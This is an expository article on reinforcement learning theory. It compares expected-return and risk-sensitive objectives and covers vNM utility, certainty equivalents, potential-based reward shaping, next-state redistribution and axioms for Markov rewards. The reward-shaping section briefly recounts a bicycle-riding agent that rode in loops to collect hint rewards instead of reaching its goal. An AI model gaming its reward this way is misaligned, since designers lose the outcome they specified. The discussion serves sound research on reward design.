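# Expected return and risk-sensitive objectives in reinforcement learning: what each assumes and which reward changes each tolerates

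## Returns, lotteries and attitudes to risk

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action, then the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a number called the reward. The standard objective is to make the sum of rewards as large as possible on average. Using the average already implies an attitude to risk, because the average does not measure how widely the sum varies from one run to the next. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning takes much of its vocabulary from an older account of attitudes to risk, mostly about money, by economists and decision theorists.

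### The decision process and its return

The usual model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, define it by six items: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Their reward depends on the state s and the action a. Others add the next state s′ and write R(s, a, s′), so that the reward for an action can also depend on the state it leads to.

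A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. The return G of a trajectory is its discounted sum of rewards:

G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps after the start adds 7.29 to the return. Tasks that end after a limited number of steps do not need discounting and can use γ = 1.

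The starting state, the agent's actions and the environment's transitions can all be random, so the return G is random too. For a given policy and environment, the probability distribution of G is called the return distribution, and its mean is the expected return, J = E[G]. Most methods model only this mean, but Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) argued for modelling the whole distribution in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*.

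Expected return ranks all policies from worst to best, and this ranking is the policy order. Skalse and Abate care about the whole order, not just the optimal policy, because training seldom finds that policy in a complex environment. The objective therefore also has to rank imperfect policies correctly. An objective that ranks policies only by the mean of the return G is risk-neutral.

A small case of theirs shows what risk neutrality commits an agent to. The agent has one decision to make, and then the task ends. A safe action returns 5 for sure. A gamble returns 11 or 0 with equal chance, so its mean is

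½ · 11 + ½ · 0 = 5.5.

Given a choice between a certain return of 5 and a coin flip between 11 and 0, an agent that maximizes expected return chooses the coin flip, because its mean is 5.5. Such an agent is risk-neutral and ignores the spread of returns, so it is indifferent between this coin flip and one between 1,000,011 and −1,000,000, which also has a mean of 5.5. Someone who prefers the certain 5 needs a different way to rank return distributions.

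### Lotteries and the four axioms

Decision theorists call any option with known probabilities over outcomes a lottery. The outcomes need not be numbers. *Choice under Uncertainty* (Levin, 2006) uses the example of a football game with the outcomes "Stanford wins", "Cal wins" and "tie". In reinforcement learning, the outcomes are trajectories, and each policy defines a lottery over them.

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (vNM) worked out when a person's preferences between lotteries amount to maximizing the average of a single number attached to each outcome. That number is the outcome's utility. Their answer, in the form that Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, give it, consists of four axioms:

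- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: a person who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

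Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) give an example of Independence in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin flip that gives you an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to a flip of the same coin that gives you a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. Continuity looks doubtful when one outcome is terrible. It implies that some small enough chance of death is worth accepting for £10, which many people deny. Stefánsson replies, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, that the same people would presumably cross a street, at some small risk of death, to pick up a £10 note.

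By the vNM theorem, preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the person ranks lotteries by E[u] for some utility function u. The proof in Levin's notes also shows how to measure u. The best lottery gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0. The utility of any lottery in between is the probability p at which the person is indifferent between that lottery and a mixture that yields the best lottery with probability p and the worst otherwise. Continuity guarantees that such a p exists, and Independence guarantees that there is only one.

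To apply the recipe to the choice between a sure 5 and a gamble on 11 or 0, we ask how likely the 11 must be before the person gives up the 5. A risk-neutral person's threshold is 5/11, about 0.45, so they would take the gamble at even odds, while someone with a threshold of 0.67 would keep the 5.

The choice of 1 and 0 for the two ends was arbitrary, and this is all the freedom there is. The function u is unique up to positive affine change: au + b, with a above 0, represents the same preferences, and no other function does. The situation resembles temperature, where Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in zero point and unit but agree on whether one gap is twice another. Taking the square root of a utility is not an affine change. It keeps the order of all sure outcomes and can still reverse the order of lotteries. (A vNM utility over whole histories is also not yet a reward for single steps;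 Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, about putting the same transition in front of different histories, to get a Markov reward.)

Independence has drawn the most criticism, and an example from the economist Maurice Allais shows why. Many people prefer £2,400 for sure to a 33-in-34 chance of £2,500, but also prefer a 33% chance of £2,500 to a 34% chance of £2,400. No utility function fits both choices. With u(£0) set to 0, the first requires 34u(£2,400) > 33u(£2,500), and the second requires the opposite. Some theorists conclude that these people have made a mistake, and others that "£0 after turning down a sure £2,400" is a worse outcome than plain £0 and deserves its own utility. Several philosophers think the preferences are rational and the axiom is wrong. Stefánsson reports that the dominant view among economists is still that expected utility theory is a sound guide to rational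 choice, even where it fails to predict what people do.

### Curvature and the certainty equivalent

When outcomes are amounts of something, the shape of u determines the attitude to risk. A person is risk-averse if she prefers receiving the mean of any lottery for certain to playing the lottery, so that E[u(X)] ≤ u(E[X]) for every lottery X. By Jensen's inequality, this holds exactly when u is concave, meaning that each further unit adds less utility than the one before. A linear u makes her risk-neutral, and a convex u, where each further unit adds more utility, makes her risk-seeking. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage used a u that is concave over some ranges and convex over others to try to explain why some people both gamble in casinos and insure their houses.

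The certainty equivalent measures a person's attitude to risk in the units of the outcome. It is the sure amount c that the person ranks equal to the lottery X, so u(c) = E[u(X)]. The risk premium is the lottery's mean minus c. Georgiadis, in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, shows that it is positive whenever u is strictly concave and the lottery's outcome is uncertain. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) train language models towards a chosen degree of risk aversion, which they specify by a certainty equivalent. Their target is an exponential utility under which a coin flip for $100 or nothing has a certainty equivalent of about $38. An agent that meets this target prefers the flip to a sure $37 but would rather have a sure $39 than the flip.

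Now let u be the square root of the return. The safe action has utility √5 ≈ 2.24. The gamble has expected utility ½√11 + ½√0 ≈ 1.66, so the agent picks the safe action. The certainty equivalent of the gamble is (½√11)² = 11/4 = 2.75, exactly half its mean, and any sure return above 2.75 would be enough to win the agent over. The square of the return, a convex utility, pushes the certainty equivalent above the mean:

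| Utility of return x | Safe action | Gamble (expected utility) | Certainty equivalent of gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √x (concave) | 2.24 | 1.66 | 2.75 | safe action |
| x (linear) | 5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | gamble |
| x² (convex) | 25 | 60.5 | 7.78 | gamble |

Replacing √x with 3√x + 7 changes the utilities to 13.71 and 11.97, but the agent still picks the safe action and the certainty equivalent is still 2.75, as the uniqueness result predicts.

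One person is more risk-averse than another if her certainty equivalent for every lottery is no higher than the other's. Levin gives a local test, which John Pratt proved equivalent in 1964, that her coefficient of absolute risk aversion, −u″(x)/u′(x), is at least as high as the other's at every x. For square-root utility, the coefficient is 1/(2x), so absolute risk aversion falls as amounts grow.

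The economist Matthew Rabin showed that the curvature of a utility function cannot plausibly explain human caution over small sums. If a risk-averse person who maximizes expected utility would turn down a coin flip to win $105 or lose $100 at every level of wealth, she must also turn down a coin flip that could lose her $2,000, however much she could win. To justify the small refusal, the curve has to bend a little at every level of wealth, and these bends compound into extreme caution over larger sums.

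Philosophers raise the more basic objection that two people may both insist every pound is worth the same to them, yet only one may accept an even bet of £100, simply because they feel differently about taking chances. In the vNM framework they cannot both be right about themselves, since different choices mean different utility functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four major challenges to the idea that expected utility theory covers all rational preferences. Economists traditionally reply that utility is only a compact description of choices, not of what goes on in anyone's head.

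### Risk in money and risk in return

That reply is harder to give in reinforcement learning. A vNM utility is derived from a person's choices between lotteries, so by construction nobody is averse to risk in her own utility. A reward function is usually written by a designer before the agent has chosen anything. So it makes sense to ask whether the agent should be averse to risk in the sum of those rewards, and the answer does not follow from the agent's attitude to money. Stefánsson makes the corresponding point that the expected utility formula assumes neutrality to risk in utility but assumes nothing about attitudes to risk in outcomes.

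Skalse and Abate describe a choice between $900,000 for sure and a 50% chance of $2,000,000. The gamble has the higher mean, $1,000,000, but most people would take the sure money. An agent that maximizes expected return will also take it if its reward is concave enough in money. For example, if the reward is the square root of the dollars, the sure money gives a reward of about 949 and the gamble an expected reward of about 707. This agent is risk-averse about money even though it still maximizes expected return.

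The same agent, offered a sure return of 5 or an even chance of 11 or 0, takes the gamble because its expected return is 5.5. In dollars, the choice is between a sure $25 and an even chance of $121 or nothing. The agent's certainty equivalent for the gamble is a reward of 5.5, or $30.25. This is half the gamble's mean of $60.50, so the agent is risk-averse in dollars, but it is risk-neutral in reward because 5.5 is also the gamble's mean reward. To make the agent refuse, someone would have to apply a second concave transformation, for instance by ranking policies by the expected square root of the return.

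The term "risk-averse" means little unless one specifies what the agent is risk-averse in. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from the research organisation Forethought, argues for training AI systems to be risk-averse in resources, so that they would choose $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Forethought describes this kind of risk aversion, diminishing marginal utility, as compatible with expected utility maximization.

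With more than one step, a concave reward may not make an agent averse to risk in its total money. Suppose a task has two steps and no discounting, and the reward at each step is the square root of the dollars the agent receives at that step. Under one policy, a coin flip decides which step pays $100, so the agent always ends with $100 and a return of 10. Under another, the coin flip decides whether both steps pay $100 or neither does, so the agent ends with $200 and a return of 20, or with nothing and a return of 0. The expected return is 10 under both policies, so the agent is indifferent between a sure $100 and a coin flip for $200. An agent maximizing the expected square root of its total dollars would prefer the sure $100, which scores 10 against 7.07 for the coin flip. The concave reward discourages spread within each step's payment, but the agent is still neutral to spread in the sum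 of the rewards, like any maximizer of expected return.

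## Reward changes that expected return cannot detect

An agent that ranks policies by expected return will keep the same ranking if a designer multiplies every reward by the same positive number, adds a term that cancels out along each trajectory, or moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the action's mean reward the same. This is because expectation is linear, meaning that the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, and multiplying a quantity by a constant multiplies its mean by the same constant.

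### Expected return is linear in the reward

To find a policy's expected return, one can add up rewards by type of transition instead of step by step. Let η(s, a, s′) be the average number of times that the policy takes action a in state s and lands in s′, where an occurrence at step t counts as γᵗ. Then

J = Σ η(s, a, s′) · R(s, a, s′),

with the sum running over all transitions. The weights η make up the policy's occupancy measure. They depend on the policy and the environment but not on the reward, so J is a linear function of R.

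Multiplying every reward by a positive constant c also multiplies every policy's expected return J by c, so the ranking of policies stays the same. A negative c would reverse the ranking, and c = 0 would give every policy the same expected return.

Because expected return is linear in the reward, a second reward function F adds its expected return under each policy to that policy's original expected return. A designer can therefore add F without changing how policies rank if F has the same expected return under every policy.

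### Potential shaping

In many tasks reward is rare, perhaps given only at a goal, and an agent may wander for a long time before it gets any. Designers often add extra rewards as hints along the way, which is called reward shaping, but a careless hint can change the task. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm gave hints to an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal, and it rode in a loop instead, collecting the hint reward repeatedly.

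Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of hint that avoids this. The designer picks any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and adds

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. Take a corridor of three states and then a goal, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 10 for reaching the goal on the third step. Let the potentials of the three states be 1, 2 and 3, and that of the goal 0. The shaping terms along the corridor are 0.8, 0.7 and −3, so the agent now receives 0.8, 0.7 and 7 instead of 0, 0 and 10. It gets encouragement from the first step. If it turns back from the second state to the first, it pays 1.1, more than the 0.8 it earned on the way out, so pacing back and forth is not a source of income.

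The discounted sum of the shaping terms shows why the hints are harmless. The first three steps contribute:

- step 0: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- step 1: γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- step 2: γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The positive term in each line cancels the negative term in the next, like the sections of a telescope sliding into each other. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows, and the shaped return is

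G′ = G − Φ(s₀).

In the corridor, the discounted shaping terms are 0.8, 0.63 and −2.43. They add up to −1, which is −Φ(s₀), so the return falls from 8.1 to 7.1. Any other route from the same start also loses exactly 1. Since the agent does not choose its starting state, every policy's expected return falls by the mean of Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies does not change.

Shaping does not change what the agent should do, but it can help the agent learn. Many algorithms keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of the expected return from taking an action in a state and then following a given policy. Shaping lowers the true Q-value of every action in state s by Φ(s), so the differences between actions stay the same. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial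 Q-values are based on Φ. A good potential therefore helps in the same way as starting with better estimates of the Q-values.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any reward change other than positive scaling and potential shaping can make the agent's new optimal policy suboptimal for the original task, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

### Terminal states and per-step constants

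The cancellation is incomplete when an episode ends after n steps, because γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains. Suppose there is no discounting and two exits are each one step away, one with a reward of 5 and the other with a reward of 3. If the start and the better exit have potential 0 and the worse exit has potential 4, shaping raises the worse exit's return to 7, and the agent now chooses it.

With discounting, an agent that stayed in the exit forever would keep receiving γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ) at every step, and these rewards would add up to −γⁿΦ(sₙ). An episode that ends at the exit omits them, which leaves an extra γⁿΦ(sₙ) in the return. The usual remedy is to set Φ to 0 at every terminal state. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) credits this condition to later work by Grześ (2017), not to the original theorem. The leftover term only has to be independent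 of the agent's actions, and making it zero is the simplest way to ensure that.

Training often creates the same problem artificially, by cutting long runs into short episodes that can stop in any state. Grześ solves this by treating the potential of the last state as 0, whichever state that is. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) keeps nonzero potentials there, which gives up the guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same in exchange for a stronger effect on learning speed.

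The condition on terminal states also explains when a designer can safely add a constant c to the reward at every step. If the task never ends and γ is below 1, every trajectory gains

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ).

Adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the discounted return of every infinite trajectory. With γ = 0.9 and c = 1, every return rises by 10, so the order of policies cannot change. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that this is a special case of potential shaping, with Φ = c/(γ − 1) at every state. In this example, the potential is −10 everywhere, and γΦ − Φ = −9 + 10 = 1, which equals c.

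A constant potential other than 0 breaks the rule that terminal states have potential 0, so the argument fails for tasks that end. An episode of T steps gains cT without discounting, and longer episodes gain more if c is positive. Suppose an agent can reach an exit worth 10 in 3 steps or an exit worth 12 in 10 steps:

| Constant added per step | Return of the 3-step route | Return of the 10-step route | Better route |
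|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 | 10-step |
| −1 | 7 | 2 | 3-step |
| +1 | 13 | 22 | 10-step |

The preference flips at c = −2/7, about −0.29. A small penalty per step is a common way to make an agent hurry, and it works because adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best. With a bonus of 1 per step, the agent would get an even higher return by never leaving, if the task allows that. If all episodes have the same length, the constant does not change which policy is best.

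### Next-state redistribution

Potential shaping is safe whatever the transition probabilities are, but a designer who knows them can safely make other changes too. Suppose an action leads to one of two next states with equal probability, and the reward is 11 for one and 0 for the other. Replacing both rewards with 5.5 leaves the action's expected reward the same, and so does replacing them with 1,000,011 and −1,000,000.

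Next-state redistribution is any change from R₁ to R₂ for which

E[R₁(s, a, S′)] = E[R₂(s, a, S′)] for every state s and action a,

where S′ is the random next state. The definition also allows any change at all to the reward for a transition with probability 0. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, introduced it under the name S′-redistribution.

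Replacing R₁ with R₂ preserves the policy order under J. Given the state and action at step t, the mean reward for that step is the same under both, and J is the expected discounted sum of these means. J is therefore the same for every policy, whereas shaping can shift it by a constant. The returns of individual trajectories can still change enormously, so the value of a criterion that depends on their spread will generally change.

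This freedom disappears if the reward depends only on the state and action, because there is then nothing to redistribute across next states. The freedom also depends on the exact transition probabilities. If the chance of the first next state rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the action with rewards 11 and 0 has an expected reward of 6.6, while the version with 1,000,011 and −1,000,000 has an expected reward of about 200,007. Skalse and colleagues prove a general result. If two environments differ in the transition probabilities for a state and action, redistributions that are harmless in one can give that action any expected reward in the other. A reward function learned in a simulator from data that cannot distinguish such redistributions therefore comes with no guarantee about what it will reward in the real world.

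### Nothing else preserves the policy order

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the list is complete. In a given environment, two reward functions produce the same policy order if and only if some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and next-state redistribution, in any order, turns the first into the second. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and that the agent can reach every state.

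Counting dimensions helps explain why. With two states and two actions, a reward function consists of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 numbers. Redistribution can vary these in 4 independent directions, one for each state-action pair, and shaping adds 2 more, one for each state. That leaves 2 dimensions. The occupancy measures of all policies form a 2-dimensional region, so rankings of policies can depend on both remaining dimensions. Two linear functions that rank all the points of such a region in the same way can differ only by a positive factor and a constant. The policy order therefore determines only an angle in a plane and leaves the reward function's other 7 degrees of freedom undetermined.

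The numerical distance between two reward functions is therefore a poor guide to whether they rank policies the same way. Skalse and Abate point out that a large positive multiple of R can be far from R and still rank all policies identically. If R is instead multiplied by a tiny positive number, the resulting reward function is close to its own negative, even though the two rank policies in opposite orders.

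### The invariance catalogue

Skalse and colleagues put such results into a general framework. For anything that can be computed from a reward function, such as its optimal policies or the returns of its trajectories, they group together all reward functions that give the same result. They call this division of reward functions into classes the invariance partition.

When the computed object is the data used to learn a reward, the partition shows which rewards cannot be told apart even with unlimited data. When the object is something to be computed from the learned reward, the partition shows which errors in that reward do not matter. The data are sufficient for computing that object exactly when every class of rewards that the data cannot distinguish lies inside one class of rewards that give the same result.

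The table below gives the main results for a fixed environment. The row on the policy order comes from Skalse and Abate, since the 2023 paper left that case to future work. In every row, the rewards for impossible transitions can take any value.

| Object computed from the reward | Changes that leave it the same |
|---|---|
| Returns of full trajectories | Potential shaping with Φ = 0 at every starting state |
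| Ranking of lotteries over trajectories by mean return | Positive scaling; potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state |
| Q-values | Next-state redistribution |
| Policy order | Positive scaling; potential shaping; next-state redistribution |
| Set of optimal policies | Any change that keeps exactly the same actions optimal in every state |

Observing returns rules out redistribution but not all shaping. Observing Q-values rules out shaping but not redistribution, so having both kinds of data narrows down the reward further than having either alone.

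Comparisons between trajectories are a popular source of data, but even error-free comparisons may not be enough to find an optimal policy in a random environment. Suppose a person ranks trajectories by return and never makes a mistake. We might learn that a return of 11 beats 5, and 5 beats 0, but not whether 5 beats an even chance of 11 or 0. That depends on the sizes of the gaps between returns, and her rankings only give their order.

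Suppose a person comparing trajectories sometimes makes mistakes, and the log-odds of her preferring one trajectory to another are proportional to the difference in their returns. With enough repeated comparisons, her error rates reveal those differences. Skalse and colleagues stress that this inference depends heavily on the assumed form of the noise.

### Why optimal policies tolerate more

To preserve the set of optimal policies, a change only has to respect the line between the best actions and the rest. Skalse and colleagues express this with an arbitrary function Ψ of the state. A new reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as R₁ if and only if some Ψ satisfies

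E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁. Ψ then turns out to be the best expected return available from each state under R₂. The condition puts no limit on how far the left side may fall below the right for a suboptimal action, and this is where the extra freedom comes from.

For example, suppose an agent makes one choice among three actions with rewards of 10, 9 and 0. Lowering the 9 to 1 changes neither the optimal policy nor the order of the three actions, but it does change how they rank against policies that randomize. A policy that flips a coin between the first and last actions has an expected return of 5, so it was worse than always taking the middle action and is now better. To preserve the order of all policies, the middle reward has to stay nine tenths of the way from the worst to the best.

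This matters when training ends with a suboptimal policy. An agent that settles on the middle action loses a tenth of the available return under the original reward, but appears to lose nine tenths under the altered reward.

Lowering the middle action by 8 preserved the optimal policy only because that action was not the best to begin with. With values of 5, 9 and 0, the same change would have made the first action optimal. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that the extra tolerance vanishes if the designer has to choose an added term F without knowing the original reward R. If F preserves the optimal policies for every possible R, it must do so for R = 0, under which all policies are optimal. All policies are then optimal under F alone, so they all have the same expected return under F. Adding F to any other reward therefore changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, which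 preserves the whole policy order.

### Comparison with the freedom of a vNM utility

A vNM utility u is unique up to au + b, with a > 0. If the outcomes are trajectories and the utility is the return G, the same freedom applies to G. Skalse and colleagues show which reward changes correspond to it. The factor a corresponds exactly to scaling the reward R by a, which multiplies every return by a. The constant b corresponds to the case of potential shaping where Φ = −b at every starting state, which adds b to every return.

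Once a designer has fixed Φ at the starting states, Φ can take any value at the other non-terminal states without affecting the return of any trajectory. This part of potential shaping changes only how the return is divided among the steps. Because u is a utility of whole trajectories, it doesn't represent that division.

The potential may also differ between starting states, in which case the change to G is not affine. If Φ is 0 at one starting state and 100 at another, the return of every trajectory from the second falls by 100. Policies cannot influence where they start, so their order does not change. But a person choosing between trajectories from different starting states might well reverse her preference.

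Next-state redistribution is even further from anything vNM theory allows, since it can change the returns of two trajectories by different amounts even when they begin in the same state. vNM theory measures the utility of an outcome by comparing it with arbitrary mixtures of the best and worst outcomes, but an agent can choose only among the lotteries its available policies produce. If an action yields 11 or 0 at even odds, no policy that takes it can change those odds, so rankings by expected return depend only on the average, 5.5. Ranking by the expected square root of the return would distinguish the coin flip, which scores 1.66, from a sure 5.5, which scores 2.35.

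## When a preference about risk can be written as a reward

An agent that ranks policies by the expected square root of the return prefers a guaranteed return of 5 to a coin flip between 11 and 0. If that is the only decision in the task, replacing every reward with its square root gives a risk-neutral agent the same preference. In a longer task, the new rewards no longer add up to the square root of the original return, and it is unclear whether any other reward function would produce the same preferences.

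### Rewards that depend on the whole history

If a reward may depend on everything that came before, the vNM axioms are enough. Let h be a history, meaning the sequence of everything the agent has observed and done so far, and let h·t be the same history with one more transition t at the end. Given a utility u over histories, Bowling and colleagues define the reward for t as the utility that it adds:

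r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

These rewards telescope along a trajectory, so their sum is the utility of the whole trajectory minus that of the empty history. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that we can think of every goal as maximizing the expected sum of some reward. If rewards can depend on the history, the hypothesis is true of every vNM preference over histories, whatever the attitude to risk.

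The difficulty is that the reward depends on h. If u is the square root of the total so far, a payment of 5 raises u by √5 ≈ 2.24 for an agent that has collected nothing, but by only √16 − √11 ≈ 0.68 for one that has collected 11. In general, computing such a reward requires remembering the whole history, and Bowling and colleagues note that this may be too much for a bounded agent or even for an outside observer who hands out the rewards.

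The reward collected so far also changes what the agent should do. Suppose it has collected w and now chooses between a sure 5 and the coin flip for 11 or 0. The sure payment gives √(w + 5), and the flip gives ½√(w + 11) + ½√w. The two are equal at w = 10.125, so the agent should take the sure 5 when w is lower and gamble when it is higher.

If the agent faces this choice in the same state regardless of what it has collected, it has to remember w to act well. But with a Markov reward and expected return, there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. No Markov reward can therefore reproduce the square-root preference in this task.

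### The axiom that makes a reward Markov

Bowling and colleagues worked out what a preference must satisfy, beyond the vNM axioms, for the reward to depend on the transition t alone. They call the condition temporal γ-indifference. Let t·A be the lottery A with the transition t placed in front of every history in it. In terms of utilities, the condition is

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)] for all lotteries A and B.

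Placing t in front of both lotteries multiplies the gap between them by γ(t). This factor lies between 0 and 1 and may depend on t but not on A or B.

Their own statement of the axiom avoids utilities and uses an indifference between two mixtures. When γ(t) = 1 for every transition, both mixtures are fair coin flips:

½(t·h₁) + ½h₂ ~ ½(t·h₂) + ½h₁.

Suppose a person will experience one of two histories, h₁ or h₂, each with probability ½, and t will be placed in front of one of them. The axiom requires her to be indifferent to which one. Let t pay 5, h₁ pay 11 and h₂ pay 0. If t goes in front of h₁, she ends with 16 or 0, and if it goes in front of h₂, she ends with 11 or 5. Both gambles have a mean of 8, so a risk-neutral person is indifferent. Someone with square-root utility has an expected utility of 2 for the first gamble and about 2.78 for the second, so she violates the axiom by preferring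 t in front of the poorer history, h₂.

Choosing a γ(t) below 1 does not help her, because the axiom allows only one factor per transition and her utility gaps shrink by different factors. Putting a payment of 5 first shrinks the gap between 11 and 0 from 3.32 to 1.76, a factor of 0.53, and the gap between 4 and 0 from 2 to 0.76, a factor of 0.38.

The theorem of Bowling and colleagues is that a preference satisfies the four vNM axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if it has a utility with

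u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where the empty history has utility 0. One direction of the proof takes two lines. Let A be the single history h and B the empty history. The axiom then gives u(t·h) − u(t) = γ(t)u(h), and it only remains to define r(t) as u(t). Unrolling the recursion gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) and so on, which is the usual discounted return when γ(t) is the same for all transitions.

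The reward in this theorem is unique up to a positive factor, which rules out potential shaping. The preference ranks histories of every length, including those with a single transition, and each r(t) is the utility of a single-transition history. Shaping would change these utilities.

Bowling and colleagues extend preferences from histories to policies by assuming that one policy is at least as good as another if, from some length n onwards, its distribution over n-step histories is always at least as good. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe this as a natural view but one choice among several. David Abel co-wrote both papers.

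### Related axioms and discounts above 1

Two earlier axiomatic derivations of the recursion differ mainly in how large the factor on the future may be. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) starts from preferences over lotteries of finite trajectories and adds an axiom called memorylessness. Under this axiom, if two lotteries over what happens next both start in the state where a trajectory ends, placing that trajectory in front of both must not change which lottery is better.

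The square-root agent violates this axiom, because it prefers the sure 5 when it has nothing and the coin flip when it has 20. An agent that satisfies it has the same preferences over futures with and without the transition t in front. By the uniqueness of vNM utility, u(t·τ) must then be a positive affine function of u(τ), where τ is the rest of the trajectory:

u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ).

The multiplier m(t) can be any positive number. Bowling and colleagues prove that memorylessness is equivalent to their own axiom if γ(t) is allowed to exceed 1. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also give a stronger axiom, additivity, which forces m(t) = 1 and so yields a plain sum of rewards.

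Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, ranks prospects, each a pair of a state and a policy to follow from there, rather than trajectories or policies. Pitis argues that a trajectory alone leaves it unclear whether to judge what happened or what could have happened, for instance when an agent took a risk that happened to turn out well. Besides the vNM axioms, the main requirement is dynamic consistency, which means that the agent must rank its plans for the future the same way just before taking an action and just after, while the action's outcome is still unknown.

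| Condition added to the vNM axioms | What the preference ranks | Factor on future utility |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic consistency and two further axioms | Lotteries over prospects | Any positive number, if the future is discounted in the long run |
| Memorylessness | Lotteries over finite trajectories | Any positive number |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Lotteries over finite histories | Between 0 and 1 |
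| Additivity | Lotteries over finite trajectories | Exactly 1 |

Repeating a transition with a factor above 1 forever could make utility grow without limit. The decision theorists Meyer and Epstein, who derived nearly the same recursion in 1976 and 1983, ruled out such factors by assuming that every conceivable trajectory has bounded utility. Pitis replies that many conceivable trajectories can never occur. For example, a chess agent doesn't need to evaluate a game in which it plays the same opening pawn move forever.

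Pitis also shows that a fixed discount can reverse a preference. In his example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three paths and can jump down a level but never climb back. Staying on the low path has utility 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. With γ = 0.9, the rewards that match the utility of the best behaviour give −20 for staying on the middle path and −30 for staying on the high path, so the middle path wrongly ranks above the high one.

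Pitis proves that, for any fixed γ below 1, exactly one reward function gives the correct utility to the optimal policy and to any behaviour that deviates from it only once. Even this reward can rank policies that deviate repeatedly in the wrong order. Its formula also contains the utilities of optimal behaviour, so a designer would have to solve the task before writing the reward.

### A fixed discount leaves no room for curvature

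Skalse and Abate keep the discount fixed, as most reinforcement learning does, and ask whether a second reward function can have a return that is a curved function of the first one's. Their theorem rules this out for γ of at least 0.5. If two reward functions put all trajectories in the same order by return, then

G₁ = b·G₂ + a for some a and some positive b.

Three transitions with rewards 0, 5 and 11 show why. Let γ = 0.9, so that the weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10. Repeating the transition with reward 5 forever gives a return of 50. A trajectory made only of the other two transitions also returns exactly 50 if its steps with reward 11 have a total weight of 50/11, about 4.55. Such a trajectory exists because, for γ of at least 0.5, one can pick steps whose weights add up to any number between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), much as binary digits can produce any fraction.

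A second reward function that ranks all trajectories the same way as the original must also give these two trajectories equal returns. Its reward for the middle transition must therefore be 5/11 (about 0.45) of the way from its lowest reward to its highest, as in the original. Taking square roots of the original rewards would put it 2.24/3.32 (about 0.67) of the way. The same argument fixes the relative position of every other transition.

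It follows that no reward function has a return equal to an exponential, power, logarithmic or quadratic utility of the original return, unless the original return is the same for every trajectory. Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem needs γ to be at least 0.5, but it does need some lower limit. With γ = 0.1, rewards of 0, 5 and 11 put all trajectories in the same order as rewards of 0, 6 and 11, because the first step at which two trajectories differ always outweighs everything after it, yet the two returns are not affinely related. The open question has little practical importance, since designers typically set γ to 0.9 or more.

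The theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including those the environment makes impossible. It has exceptions if only possible trajectories count. Suppose the environment is a tree, so that the agent can reach each state by only one route, and the agent earns nothing after reaching a leaf. The state then determines the whole past, and a designer can choose rewards that make the new return any function of the original return.

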